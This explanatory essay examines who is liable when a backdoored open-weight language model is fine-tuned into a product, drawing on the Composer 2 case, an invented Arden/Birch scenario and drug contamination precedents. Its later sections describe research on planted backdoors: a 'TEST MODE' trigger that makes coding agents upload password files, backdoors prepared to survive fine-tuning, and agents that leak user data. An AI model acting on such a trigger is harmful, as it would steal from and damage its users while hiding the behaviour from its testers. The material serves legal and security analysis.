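# Who is responsible when a backdoored base model is fine-tuned into a product

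## The chain from a base model to a product

Companies that sell AI products often start from a model that another firm trained. They download it or rent access to it, train it further for a narrower purpose, and sell software that runs on the result. This saves them a lot of money, because few firms can afford the computing power to train a large language model from scratch. However, the seller also takes on whatever the first firm, or an intruder in its systems, put into the model. If that includes hidden malicious behaviour, a customer may lose data or money through a product whose seller did not know about the behaviour. Lawyers and engineers are still working out which companies in the chain should have checked for it and which should pay for the harm.

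### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a fixed procedure and a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, which account for nearly all the differences in behaviour between models. Nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. A reviewer can find and delete the lines of ordinary software that contain a malicious instruction, but the weights that produce the same behaviour in a model look like the billions of others around them.

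The firm behind a closed model keeps the weights private, controls who may use the model and decides when to update it. Anyone may download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) calls such a release effectively irreversible, since the developer cannot withdraw every copy or see how people use it. Buytaert, who founded the free web-publishing system Drupal, supports open weights, so he has little motive to exaggerate this. A developer who discovers a backdoor after release can publish a clean version and a warning, but cannot make anyone switch.

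A base model is the model a downstream firm starts from, whatever training it has already had. Engineers sometimes keep the term for a model fresh from its first training on raw text, but many firms start from models that have been through several further rounds. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model, and the app's developer trains it further on data from two hospitals. The app has four contributors, not counting the suppliers of computing power.

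Fine-tuning is further training of a base model for a narrower use. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Adapter fine-tuning leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers to correct their effect. A common version is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a table of weights W with d rows and k columns, the LoRA correction is the product of two thin tables, B (d rows and r columns) and A (r rows and k columns). The model then uses W + BA in place of W. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter about 131,000, less than 1% of that. A firm that uses an adapter therefore sells a product that still contains all the base developer's weights, plus a small correction.

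Fine-tuning often has two stages. In the supervised stage, the firm collects examples of the task done well and adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to produce the same output. In the reinforcement stage, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put software-repair models through both stages. In their reinforcement stage, an attempt scored 1 if it solved the problem, a partial score if it failed but resembled the correct repair, and 0 if the model offered no repair. This kind of scoring improves performance on the tasks the firm included, but it doesn't directly affect how the model responds to an input the firm doesn't know about.

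### A real chain: Composer 2

Cursor is a coding tool made by the US company Anysphere. In March 2026, Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model that writes and repairs software. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. Anysphere first continued Kimi's general training on mostly code, then added a short supervised stage on coding tasks. It then used large-scale reinforcement learning in settings that imitated real Cursor sessions, updating all the parameters. Cursor's Lee Robinson estimated that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The company confirmed the link to Kimi after users spotted references to it and asked.

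In its public reply, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor reached Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Fireworks AI hosts models for others to train and run, so a third firm stood between the base developer and the fine-tuner. A flaw in a base model can reach every product made from it, and Kimi K2.5 has gone into more than one. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists it as the base of the successor, Composer 2.5.

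There is no known allegation of a backdoor in Kimi K2.5 or in either Composer model. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2 only as an example of one firm building on another's weights. In November 2026 a report on American firms' use of Chinese models, issued jointly by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, mentioned Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash. Cursor may now drop such models because of geopolitical risk, according to Constantin (2026) in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. The committees also have a more general worry, which does bear on responsibility, that a firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

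When Cursor chose its base model, it considered how efficiently each candidate ran and tested how well it predicted Cursor's own code, what it knew about coding, and how well it kept track of a program's state. These are sensible tests of skill, but a backdoored model could do well on all of them, because a backdoor is designed to stay hidden during ordinary use. Cursor may also have run security tests.

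### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted on purpose, that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. In an experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the trigger was a short code comment containing the words "TEST MODE". When an agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) read the comment, it would issue a command to upload the project's file of passwords and keys to an attacker's server. Without the comment, the same agent in the same situation continued its task.

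They planted this behaviour with 2,345 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair showed the same situation, but one contained the trigger and the malicious command, while the other had no trigger and the normal response. The examples without the trigger make the backdoor hard to notice because they train the model to behave well whenever the trigger is absent.

The attack success rate is the probability that the model performs the malicious act when the trigger is inserted into an ordinary input. The false triggering rate is the probability that it performs the act when the input is clean, meaning without the trigger. A poisoner wants a high attack success rate and a false triggering rate of zero. In the experiment, the fine-tuned models never performed the act in 100 clean situations. A tester who does not know the trigger sees only clean situations and so notices nothing wrong.

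A backdoor works because somebody trained the model to respond to a trigger, which can be a meaningless string. There is therefore always a wrongdoer somewhere in the model's history, even if nobody can find that person. Two other problems can look the same to a victim. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into a web page or document in the hope that an agent will obey them. Nobody has tampered with the model, but it follows instructions it should ignore. In an ordinary malfunction, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, nobody causes the harm deliberately.

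### The parties, and what each can know

The base developer trains and releases the base model. A hosting site such as Hugging Face stores and distributes the weights. The fine-tuner trains the model further and sells a product built on it, and the user runs that product. The poisoner, who may be the base developer, plants the backdoor.

Buytaert would make each party responsible for what it controls: the model's creator for testing and the decision to release, the distributor for the integrity of files and information about their origin, the product builder for permissions, and the user for deliberate misuse. The principle is attractive, and it highlights the importance of permissions, which is easy to overlook. A backdoor can produce a command to delete files, but the command does damage only if the product builder has given the product permission to delete them. The scheme is less helpful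 for inherited flaws. A fine-tuner both alters the model and builds the product, so it has two of these roles, and it is unclear whether the duty to test the model stays with the original creator or passes to whoever receives the weights.

Knowledge of the risks, like control over them, is divided along the chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how others will use them. The firms that adapt the models are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they work closest to where the harm occurs. (Reed and colleagues call these firms "deployers", a word the EU's AI Act uses for users, which causes much confusion.) Users know their own purposes but may know nothing of flaws introduced earlier in the chain. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk stays invisible to the party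 at the end of the chain: a supplier knows of it but doesn't disclose it, usually for commercial reasons; the supplier doesn't know of it either; or it arises only when separate technologies are combined. An inherited backdoor can fall under either of the first two, depending on who planted it.

It is also hard to trace a fault back from the finished product. Hopkins and colleagues represent the chain as a graph in which each point is a model or a dataset and each arrow is an operation that turns one into another. They compare the final model to a blended soup, because different combinations of ingredients and operations can produce the same behaviour, so the behaviour alone does not reveal which contribution caused it. A firm usually knows its direct suppliers but may know nothing about its suppliers' suppliers. If a product misbehaves when its input contains a certain string, the cause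 could lie in the base weights, in the fine-tuning data, or in something that another firm sold to the supplier of either.

### Duty beforehand, liability afterwards

A legal duty is something a firm must do before anything goes wrong, such as testing a model, keeping records or warning customers. Liability determines who pays once harm has happened. A firm may have to compensate a victim even if it carried out every duty. If a firm neglects its duties but no harm results, it may owe its customers nothing, though a regulator might fine it.

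Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability is liability for harm caused by a defective product, with no need to prove carelessness. Recourse is the right of a party that has paid the victim to recover some or all of the money from others who are liable.

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters a great deal for hidden behaviour. Reed and colleagues say that legal responsibility for a machine's failure depends on whether the risk was foreseeable and what precautions someone took against it. This accurately describes negligence, under which a fine-tuner who tested sensibly and found nothing has a good defence. Under strict liability, the victim need only show a defect, the harm and the link between them, and the seller's care is mostly irrelevant. Reed and colleagues also object that a regulator who puts the whole burden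 on one party makes it answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. This is a strong argument about duties but a weaker one against liability, because the law can make one accessible firm pay the victim in full and then leave that firm to seek recourse from the others.

### The case of Arden and Birch

In an invented case, Arden, a company outside the EU, trains a language model and releases the weights for free. It also sells access to the same model on its own servers. Birch downloads the weights, fine-tunes them and builds a home-computer assistant that tidies files, fills in forms and looks things up on the web. Birch sells the assistant in the EU, placing it on the market after 9 December 2026. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, a strict liability law, covers software placed on the market after that date.

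The model contains a backdoor. One time in five, when the assistant reads a web page with a certain string in it, it deletes the user's files and sends the user's saved passwords to a stranger. This rate is realistic, since one of the models that Zhan and colleagues tested still had an attack success rate of 20% after both stages of fine-tuning.

| Victims | Number | Loss each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
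| Households that lose personal files | 400 | €1,500 to restore them | €600,000 |
| Businesses | 20 | €50,000 | €1,000,000 |
| All | 420 | | €1,600,000 |

The businesses make up fewer than 5% of the victims but bear more than 60% of the loss. This matters because the law treats private and commercial losses differently.

A backdoor that activates one time in five can still affect many customers. If each customer met the string exactly once, about 2,100 must have met it for 420 to suffer. But the poisoner can put the string on many pages, so the same customer may meet it repeatedly. If each encounter is independent, the chance of at least one activation after n encounters is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 49% after three encounters, 67% after five and 89% after ten. The one-in-five rate also makes complaints harder to investigate, because an engineer at Birch who opens the page in question and tries the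 assistant on it once will see nothing unusual four times out of five.

Who planted the backdoor remains open for now. The story has four versions, which differ in who was at fault, but in all of them Birch neither planted the backdoor nor knew about it.

No well-known court judgment addresses a backdoor inherited from a base model. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues still treated where liability should fall along an AI supply chain as an open question. A judge hearing a case involving Arden and Birch would have to reason from general statutes and from older cases about other products that reached the public with something harmful already inside them.

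## How poisoned ingredients passed through drug supply chains

Drug makers have long faced the same problem as Birch. A company buys an active ingredient from another firm, which made it from raw materials that several others had already handled, and sells the finished medicine under its own name. If the ingredient turns out to be poisonous, regulators have to work out who should have noticed, and courts have to decide who pays. Three well-documented cases are the blood thinner heparin in 2007–08, syrups containing diethylene glycol from 1937 onwards, and the blood-pressure drug valsartan in 2018. They ended differently, largely because the poison got in for different reasons and was much easier to detect in some cases than in others.

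### Heparin, 2007–08

Hospitals use heparin to prevent blood clots during heart surgery and kidney dialysis. It is made from pig intestine. *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), a review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a supply chain that began with thousands of small farms and workshops in Chinese villages. Traders called consolidators bought crude heparin from many workshops and mixed the batches. Changzhou SPL, a Chinese joint venture of the Wisconsin firm Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL), refined the crude heparin into the active ingredient. Baxter, which supplied about half of all heparin in the United States, made the ingredient into vials for hospitals.

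In 2007 somebody added a synthetic compound, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), to the crude heparin. Investigators found OSCS in the material that consolidators had delivered to Changzhou SPL, so it was probably added before the material reached the plant. The motive was almost certainly money. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Heparin*, disease had shrunk China's pig herds, the price of heparin more than doubled between May and November 2007, and OSCS cost about a hundredth as much to produce as heparin. One industry insider estimated that the sellers used one to three tons of OSCS and made $1 million to $3 million.

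The standard tests missed OSCS because, like heparin, it stops blood from clotting. It mimicked the real drug in routine potency tests, according to the Daily Herald's *Jury awards estate of man given contaminated drug*, so a seller could dilute heparin heavily without making it look weak. Baxter and SPL both used the methods in the US Pharmacopeia, the official book of drug standards, and contaminated batches passed.

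The other checks in the chain were weak too. Baxter began receiving the Changzhou ingredient in 2004 but did not audit the plant until 2007, relying until then on another company's assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the plant as a supplier without inspecting it, partly because it confused the plant with another site in its database. China had classified Changzhou SPL as a chemical plant, so the Chinese drug regulator probably never inspected it either. An inspection probably would not have revealed the OSCS, since Changzhou SPL itself did not know about it. But an inspector might have asked where the crude heparin came from, and Baxter would have struggled to answer. Baxter's investigators could not get in when they tried to visit the workshops and consolidators in 2008.

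SPL knew more than Baxter about the risks of its supply. Documents from a later lawsuit show that SPL worried about suppliers mixing sheep intestines with pig intestines, which it regarded as a commercial problem. An SPL employee had recommended testing its heparin with nuclear magnetic resonance, a more thorough chemical analysis, and a 1989 scientific article had already described how to tell heparin from OSCS. SPL also resold two lots that one manufacturer had rejected for failing its specifications, and both later proved to contain OSCS. These facts show that better tests were available and that SPL had a reason to use them, though not that it suspected a poison.

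#### The harm

Patients began to have severe reactions in November 2007. Their blood pressure dropped, they felt sick and they struggled to breathe, usually within minutes of receiving heparin. Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) studied 152 such reactions in dialysis patients and linked them to contaminated Baxter heparin.

The number of deaths is much less certain. Cardiovascular Business' *Baxter pays $625K in first heparin contamination suit* gives the widely repeated figures of 81 deaths and 785 severe allergic reactions. These are counts of reports, and a death report shows only that a patient died after receiving heparin. GAO looked at a slightly different set, the 94 death reports in the FDA's analyses. The FDA could not establish that contaminated heparin had caused any of these deaths, because the reports lacked detail and many of the patients were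 already gravely ill. The CDC researchers reached no conclusion on deaths either, and they warned that they had probably missed some reactions, so the true toll could be lower or higher than 81.

#### The new tests

Baxter recalled nine lots of heparin on 17 January 2008. It was ready to recall more in early February, but the FDA asked it to wait until the other main manufacturer, APP Pharmaceuticals, could cover the shortage. Baxter recalled all its heparin vials on 29 February.

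By late February FDA scientists could tell contaminated heparin from clean heparin, although they did not yet know what the contaminant was. The agency published its screening methods on 6 March and identified the contaminant as OSCS on 17 March. The US Pharmacopeia added the methods to its official standard in June, and added a more precise one in October 2009. Every routine test had missed the contaminant, but about two months after the first complaints it was easy to find. By June 2010 the FDA had tested 141 samples of imported heparin and found OSCS in three, one of them from a shipment that arrived after the crisis had ended.

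The FDA also carried out 14 inspections at 11 Chinese heparin firms during the crisis and the 20 months after it, having visited none in the 20 months before. It put seven heparin establishments on a list that allowed it to detain their shipments at the border. But two consolidators refused to give its inspectors full access, and the FDA recorded both visits as needing no further action. In 2012 Congress closed part of this gap with a law that treats a drug as adulterated if the factory that made it refuses an inspection. The FDA never found out who had added the OSCS, and nobody has been punished for doing so.

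#### The courts

Patients and their families could not reach the poisoner, so they sued the companies they could find. Most of the state cases went to Cook County, Illinois, and James Carr, a federal judge in Ohio, managed the federal ones.

The first important ruling, which applied only to Baxter, came in Illinois in late 2010. According to FiercePharma's *Judge rules against Baxter in heparin case*, the judge held before trial that heparin given to two patients was "unreasonably dangerous", the traditional phrase for a defect in American strict liability law. Baxter's executives had called the heparin defective in their testimony, but Baxter objected that they were not doctors or scientists and could not link it to any deaths. The judge replied that the issue was whether the ingredient was contaminated, which did not depend on how carefully Baxter had tested it.

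On 9 June 2011 a Cook County jury awarded $625,000 to the estate of Steven Johansen, a 63-year-old dialysis patient. *Jury Finds Against Baxter Healthcare Corporation In Nation's First Contaminated Chinese Heparin* (2011), from Nolan Law Group, which represented the plaintiffs, called the suit the first of hundreds to reach trial. The jury found against both Baxter and SPL and awarded the money for pain and suffering, according to *Jury Rules Against Baxter In Contaminated Chinese Heparin Case* (2011). The same account, which closely follows the lawyers' version, says the judge ruled during the trial that the heparin both companies sold was defective as a matter of law, which is a strict liability ruling. The lawyers also presented evidence that the companies had set no proper purity specifications and could not trace their supply chain. That evidence would support a negligence claim, but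 a finding of defect does not depend on it. Baxter's quarterly report to investors, *Form 10-Q* (2012), confirms that the whole sum was compensatory and none of it punitive.

Most other plaintiffs had more trouble. In July 2011, Carr (2011) ruled in *In re Heparin Products Liability Litigation* on which injuries the plaintiffs could blame on contaminated heparin. He dismissed claims in which the first symptoms appeared more than an hour after the dose, and claims about heparin given slowly or under the skin instead of in one large injection. He allowed claims about bleeding and clotting, and made an exception to the one-hour limit for an immune reaction to heparin that takes days to develop. He also refused to dismiss claims about heparin containing less than 15% OSCS, because the companies had not shown that smaller amounts were harmless.

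The one-hour limit decided the case of Fernando Rodrigues, who sued Baxter and a distributor, McKesson, after suffering severe swelling during a heart bypass. He had no evidence that his symptoms began within an hour of the dose. His expert argued that OSCS could act later but could not explain how, and Sutton (2014), in *Fernando Rodrigues v. Baxter Healthcare Corp*, upheld judgment for the companies. Law360's *Baxter Escapes Wrongful Death Suit In Heparin MDL* reports that another family lost because a different company had made the dose. By October 2012, most of the suits had been settled or dismissed.

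The last of the federal cases concerned Robert Allen, a radiologist who died at 45. Bloomberg Law's *Baxter Faces Trial Over Heparin, but No Punitive Damages* (2017) reports that a court in Arizona let his family go to trial against Baxter, SPL and SPL's majority owner, American Capital, on claims including strict liability and negligence. The court ruled out punitive damages, which in Arizona require proof that a company consciously disregarded a substantial risk, because the judge found no evidence of this. Someone else had added the OSCS, apparently because it would pass the standard tests, and neither Baxter nor SPL knew about it until after Allen had received the drug.

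These rulings would count against Birch in the invented case. The Illinois court treated Baxter's product as defective even though Baxter had not added the poison, did not know about it, and had run the tests that the official standard required. SPL, the supplier in Arden's position, was liable alongside Baxter. Not knowing about the poison protected the two companies only from punishment. However, one verdict and one pre-trial ruling from a single county are weak support for a general rule, and a European court would apply a different statute.

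### Diethylene glycol and the copied certificate

Diethylene glycol is a sweet, syrupy industrial solvent that destroys the kidneys. It looks like glycerine and propylene glycol, which drug makers use as the liquid base of syrups, and it is cheaper than either. Ethylene glycol, a related chemical and the main ingredient of antifreeze, is just as dangerous. Chemists have had inexpensive tests for both for decades, yet these poisonings have recurred for almost ninety years.

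The first well-known outbreak, in 1937, resulted from a manufacturer's own choice of solvent, not from fraud. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, and its chief chemist found that diethylene glycol dissolved it well. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test whether it was safe. More than 100 people died, many of them children. American law did not then require safety tests, so the FDA had to act on the label, which called the product an "elixir" and so wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. Massengill paid a fine for misbranding. In 1938 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

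Most later outbreaks began when someone further up the supply chain substituted a different ingredient. In Haiti in 1995 and 1996, at least 88 children died after taking fever syrups from a local manufacturer. The glycerine in the syrups had come from China through European traders. One of them, a Dutch firm, had the shipment tested and learned that it was not pure glycerine, but did not warn the manufacturer. American investigators later tried to find the Chinese source and failed.

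Investigators reconstructed the chain in Panama far more fully. In 2006 a government laboratory there mixed a sugar-free cough syrup from 46 barrels labelled as glycerine, which contained a good deal of diethylene glycol. A factory in eastern China had made the liquid and sold it as "TD glycerine", from a Chinese word for substitute. A state-owned trading company in Beijing bought it and sold it to a broker in Barcelona, who sold it to an importer in Panama, who supplied the laboratory. The barrels came with a certificate of analysis, a supplier's written report of tests on a batch of an ingredient, which gave their purity as 99.5%. At each sale the trader copied the result onto a new certificate and left off the previous owner's name.

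Neither the traders nor the laboratory tested the liquid. By 2007 families had reported 365 deaths, of which the Panamanian authorities had confirmed 100. As with heparin, the death toll is uncertain because many of the dead were elderly or already ill. A Panamanian court later convicted the importer's legal representative.

The certificate gave false reassurance because each copy looked like a fresh confirmation. A buyer who saw a document from the Spanish broker could not tell that the broker had retyped a claim from a distant factory. By removing the names, the traders also made it harder for anyone to ask the factory directly. Open-weight models can lose their history in the same way. If Birch had obtained Arden's model from an intermediary under another name, along with a summary of safety tests, it would want to know who ran those tests and on which version.

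The worst recent outbreaks came in 2022 and 2023. About 70 children died in the Gambia after taking syrups from the Indian company Maiden Pharmaceuticals, which denied responsibility. In Uzbekistan, 68 died after taking syrups from another Indian company, Marion Biotech. In Indonesia, more than 200 children died from syrups made by domestic firms. In autumn 2025, more than 20 children died in central India after taking Coldrif, a cough syrup from a small manufacturer in Tamil Nadu. State laboratories found that it was nearly half diethylene glycol.

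#### The Indonesian judgments

The Indonesian courts had to deal with every level of the chain. One manufacturer, Afi Farma, had bought what it believed was propylene glycol. Prosecutors said two batches were almost entirely ethylene glycol. Investigators traced the drums through several dealers to a small chemical trader, CV Samudera Chemical. They accused it of filling drums with ethylene glycol and labelling them as the product of a major international manufacturer.

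In the criminal case against Afi Farma, prosecutors argued that the company had the duty and the means to test its ingredients but had relied on its supplier's certificates. The company replied that the drug regulator had not required it to test for ethylene glycol. In November 2023, a court in Kediri, East Java, fined the chief executive and three colleagues and sentenced them to two years in prison. Prosecutors had sought a much longer sentence for the chief executive. They brought separate charges against people at the trading firms.

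More than 20 families also sued for compensation. In August 2024 a court in Jakarta ordered Afi Farma and Samudera to pay up to 60 million rupiah, about $3,900, for each child who had died or been injured. The families had asked for billions of rupiah per child. They had also sued the health ministry and the drug regulator, but the court found neither liable.

The judgments therefore placed the loss on the firm that had sold the poison and the firm that had failed to check for it. A court might understandably hesitate to make a regulator pay whenever a company breaks the rules, but the families had a reasonable complaint too. If the regulator's rules did not require the test, a careful company had little official guidance on what to do. Uzbekistan treated its officials more harshly. In 2024 a court there jailed 23 people over the deaths, including the head of the company that had imported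 the syrup and former officials responsible for approving medicines. Prosecutors said the importer had paid a bribe to avoid mandatory testing, so the case is a less useful guide to what an honest but passive regulator should owe.

### Valsartan: a poison made by accident

Valsartan lowers blood pressure, and millions of people take it every day for years. In the 2010s, many companies sold valsartan made with an active ingredient from one Chinese manufacturer, Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical. In the summer of 2018, Huahai told regulators that its valsartan contained N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which probably causes cancer in humans. Recalls followed in more than 20 countries.

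The NDMA was an unintended byproduct of a manufacturing change that Huahai had made several years earlier to raise the yield. The new process used the solvent dimethylformamide, which can break down and release a small amount of dimethylamine. In a later step, Huahai added sodium nitrite to destroy a leftover reagent. In acid, sodium nitrite turns into nitrous acid, which reacts with dimethylamine to form NDMA.

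The companies that bought the ingredient tested it for the impurities on the official list, and NDMA was not on that list. Regulators had approved the new process without spotting the problem. The FDA later acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had fully understood how NDMA could form during this process. Laboratories had been able to measure NDMA in food and beer since the 1970s, but no one had thought to test valsartan for it.

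Huahai itself may have known about the contamination. In November 2018 the FDA criticised it for failing to assess the effects of the process change and to properly investigate a customer's complaint about an unexplained signal in its test results. Patients who later sued point to a 2017 internal email suggesting that at least one company chemist knew about the NDMA a year before the recall.

Heparin patients collapsed within minutes, but nobody could tell whether NDMA had caused a particular valsartan patient's cancer. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the contaminated drug every day for four years, there would be one extra case of cancer over their lifetimes. Regulators responded by publishing test methods and setting a limit of 96 billionths of a gram of NDMA a day. Once companies knew what to look for, they found NDMA or related chemicals in several other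 common medicines.

### Where a backdoor fits

These episodes differ in whether someone contaminated the product on purpose and whether a test the industry already recognised for that ingredient would have found the poison.

| | A recognised test would have found it | Recognised tests would have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Glycol in Panama and Indonesia | Heparin |
| Accidental | The 1937 elixir | Valsartan |

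The 1937 elixir poisoning counts as accidental because Massengill chose the solvent openly, without realising it was poisonous. A simple animal test would have shown the danger.

A backdoor resembles the contaminant in heparin because someone adds it on purpose and it passes the usual tests. The heparin contaminant, OSCS, passed the potency test because it did stop blood from clotting, and a backdoored model passes because it is good at ordinary tasks. In both cases, the poisoner knows roughly what the buyer will check and makes sure that part of the product works. As with heparin, the poisoner may also never be identified, so victims can sue only the companies that passed the product on.

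Huahai's valsartan customers, like Birch, received an ingredient with a flaw that nobody had told them to look for. But an accidental impurity follows from the chemistry, so an expert can predict it by studying the process closely enough, and the same reaction will produce it in another factory. Birch cannot work out a backdoor's trigger by studying how Arden trains its models, because the trigger is a meaningless string that an intruder chose.

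A company's responsibility can also change once a test for the danger becomes available. In January 2008, the heparin industry had almost no way to detect OSCS. After 6 March, any heparin company could download a method for detecting it, and one that sold a contaminated batch the following year would have looked much more like Afi Farma. The same applies to a backdoor once somebody publishes its trigger. Suppose Arden discovers the trigger string and announces it in March, and Birch releases a new version of its assistant in June without trying the string on it. Birch would then have failed to run an easy, known test for a known danger. Its legal position would be much stronger for a version released before March, at least where liability depends on fault.

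### Where the comparison fails

Contamination can vary between batches of the same drug. Some lots of Baxter's heparin contained OSCS and others did not, so Baxter could begin by recalling only nine. Testing one drum therefore reveals little about the next. If 2% of drums are contaminated, roughly the share that the FDA found among its import samples, a company that tests five drums at random has about a 90% chance of missing the problem (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). This variation also caused trouble for plaintiffs, who had to show that a bad lot had reached a particular hospital.

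Weights do not vary in this way. Every download of Arden's model is identical unless somebody tampers with a copy. Birch can rule out tampering by comparing the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one Arden publishes. A match proves that Birch has the file Arden released, but not that the file is clean. If the released file has a backdoor, so does every faithful copy. This makes the flaw much easier to confirm, since an investigator can test a fresh copy years later. But it also means that a backdoor in a popular base model reaches every firm that downloads it, whereas mixing and chance spared many heparin patients.

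A model tester has to find the input that triggers the backdoor. OSCS was present in every contaminated vial, so an instrument could detect it whether or not it was harming anyone. FDA scientists also had clean heparin for comparison, so they could see that something was wrong before they knew what it was. Birch has no clean copy of Arden's model, and it cannot find the backdoor by reading the weights or guess the string that triggers it. The new heparin test detects OSCS from any source, but knowing one backdoor's trigger does not help much in finding the next.

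Harm from a backdoor also usually requires a second deliberate act. The poisoner, or somebody else who has learned the trigger, has to put the trigger where the product will read it. Birch may therefore be able to limit the damage after release by blocking the trigger string or restricting what its assistant can delete. The heparin poisoner had nothing more to do once the contaminated heparin had left the workshop, and probably did not want anyone to be hurt, since the deaths exposed the fraud. Baxter had no comparable way to protect a patient who had already received an injection.

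Drugs also differ from language models in having official testing standards. Baxter could say that it had run the tests the US Pharmacopeia required. Those tests turned out to be inadequate, but they gave the Arizona court a definite standard to consider when it decided whether the companies deserved punishment. No comparable standard lists the tests a language model must pass before another firm builds on it, and the rules on testing components in other industries only partly fill this gap. Without an agreed standard, neither Birch nor a victim can easily show whether Birch did enough.

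Finally, Baxter left the ingredient chemically unchanged. It dissolved the heparin in a sterile solution and filled the vials, so patients received the same OSCS that had arrived in the drum. A fine-tuner, by contrast, changes the model it buys. Birch's training may weaken Arden's backdoor, remove it or leave it intact, and Birch will not know which. Testing the base model therefore does not reliably show whether the assistant Birch sells has the backdoor, and a clean result for the assistant would not show that the base model is clean.

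## Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning

Who looks responsible depends partly on whether Birch's training removes Arden's backdoor, leaves it intact or changes it. If ordinary training reliably removed backdoors, a product that still had one would suggest that Birch had done its work badly. If training rarely affects them, Birch has passed on a flaw that it had little chance of fixing by accident. If the behaviour lay dormant until Birch's training switched it on, Arden could argue that the model it released was harmless. Researchers have produced all three outcomes in the laboratory.

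### Why clean training may leave a backdoor alone

Training changes the weights in small steps, each meant to lower the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the output in the training examples. Birch's examples show an assistant tidying files and filling in forms correctly, and none of them contains the trigger. On these examples, a model that would delete files on reading the trigger can achieve the same loss as one that would not, so nothing in the training directly favours the safe model. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward for finishing the task does not discourage a hidden behaviour if the model can still finish the task.

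Clean training can still weaken a backdoor as a side effect, because the model uses the same weights for ordinary work and for the malicious act. In Zhan and colleagues' formula, G_c is the gradient of the loss on clean examples, which is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest. G_b is the gradient of a second loss, which is low when the model reliably responds to the trigger with the malicious act. A clean training step of size η moves the weights by −ηG_c, so it changes the backdoor's loss by roughly −η(G_b · G_c). If G_b · G_c is negative, the backdoor's loss rises and the backdoor weakens; if it is positive, the backdoor strengthens; and if it is zero, the step has little effect on the backdoor.

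Zhan and colleagues measured a negative product in all three models they had given an ordinary backdoor, which is consistent with the erosion they later observed. But the formula describes a single small step, and both gradients change during training, so Birch cannot use it to predict how much of a backdoor will remain after thousands of steps.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does

In *Sleeper Agents*, an influential early study from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors that made a model write insecure code, then trained the model with rewards for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. According to Zhan and colleagues, the backdoors stayed active, and in one version the insecure code even became slightly more frequent. The study tested safety training, whereas a firm like Birch mostly trains a model to be good at a job.

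Zhan and colleagues planted their password-stealing backdoor in coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, then trained the models to repair software, as an honest fine-tuner unaware of the backdoor would. They gave each model 3,000 updates of supervised training on 5,000 successful software repairs, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. To measure how much of the backdoor remained, they inserted the trigger at a random point in each of 100 unfinished repair sessions and let the model continue each session once.

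| Parameters | Ordinary backdoor, at release | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning | Prepared poisoner, after supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Supervised training caused nearly all of the weakening of the ordinary backdoors. Reinforcement learning changed the result by at most one session in a sample of 100, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Even the 20% figure is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 29%.

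The last two columns concern a poisoner who prepared the backdoor to survive fine-tuning, without access to the fine-tuner's data. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this preparation raised the attack success rate after supervised training from 20% to 74%. After both stages of training, the versions with the ordinary and prepared backdoors each solved 27 of 300 standard repair tasks, so the preparation did not show in their scores.

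The 20% figure also depends heavily on the set-up. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the earliest point in each session, the same fine-tuned model performed the malicious act 2% of the time. An earlier version of the experiment separated the poisoner's and fine-tuner's data less strictly, and the figure after supervised training was 40%.

#### Much higher survival in web and customer-service agents

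Boisvert and colleagues got a far worse result for the fine-tuner. They planted backdoors that made agents leak user information to an outside server, then fine-tuned the agents on clean data. On customer-service tasks, the attack success rate stayed above 90% after thousands of clean examples. On web browsing, it stayed at 100%, even though the clean data came from the same dataset they had poisoned, with the malicious examples removed. The agents also got better at their ordinary tasks, at least at first.

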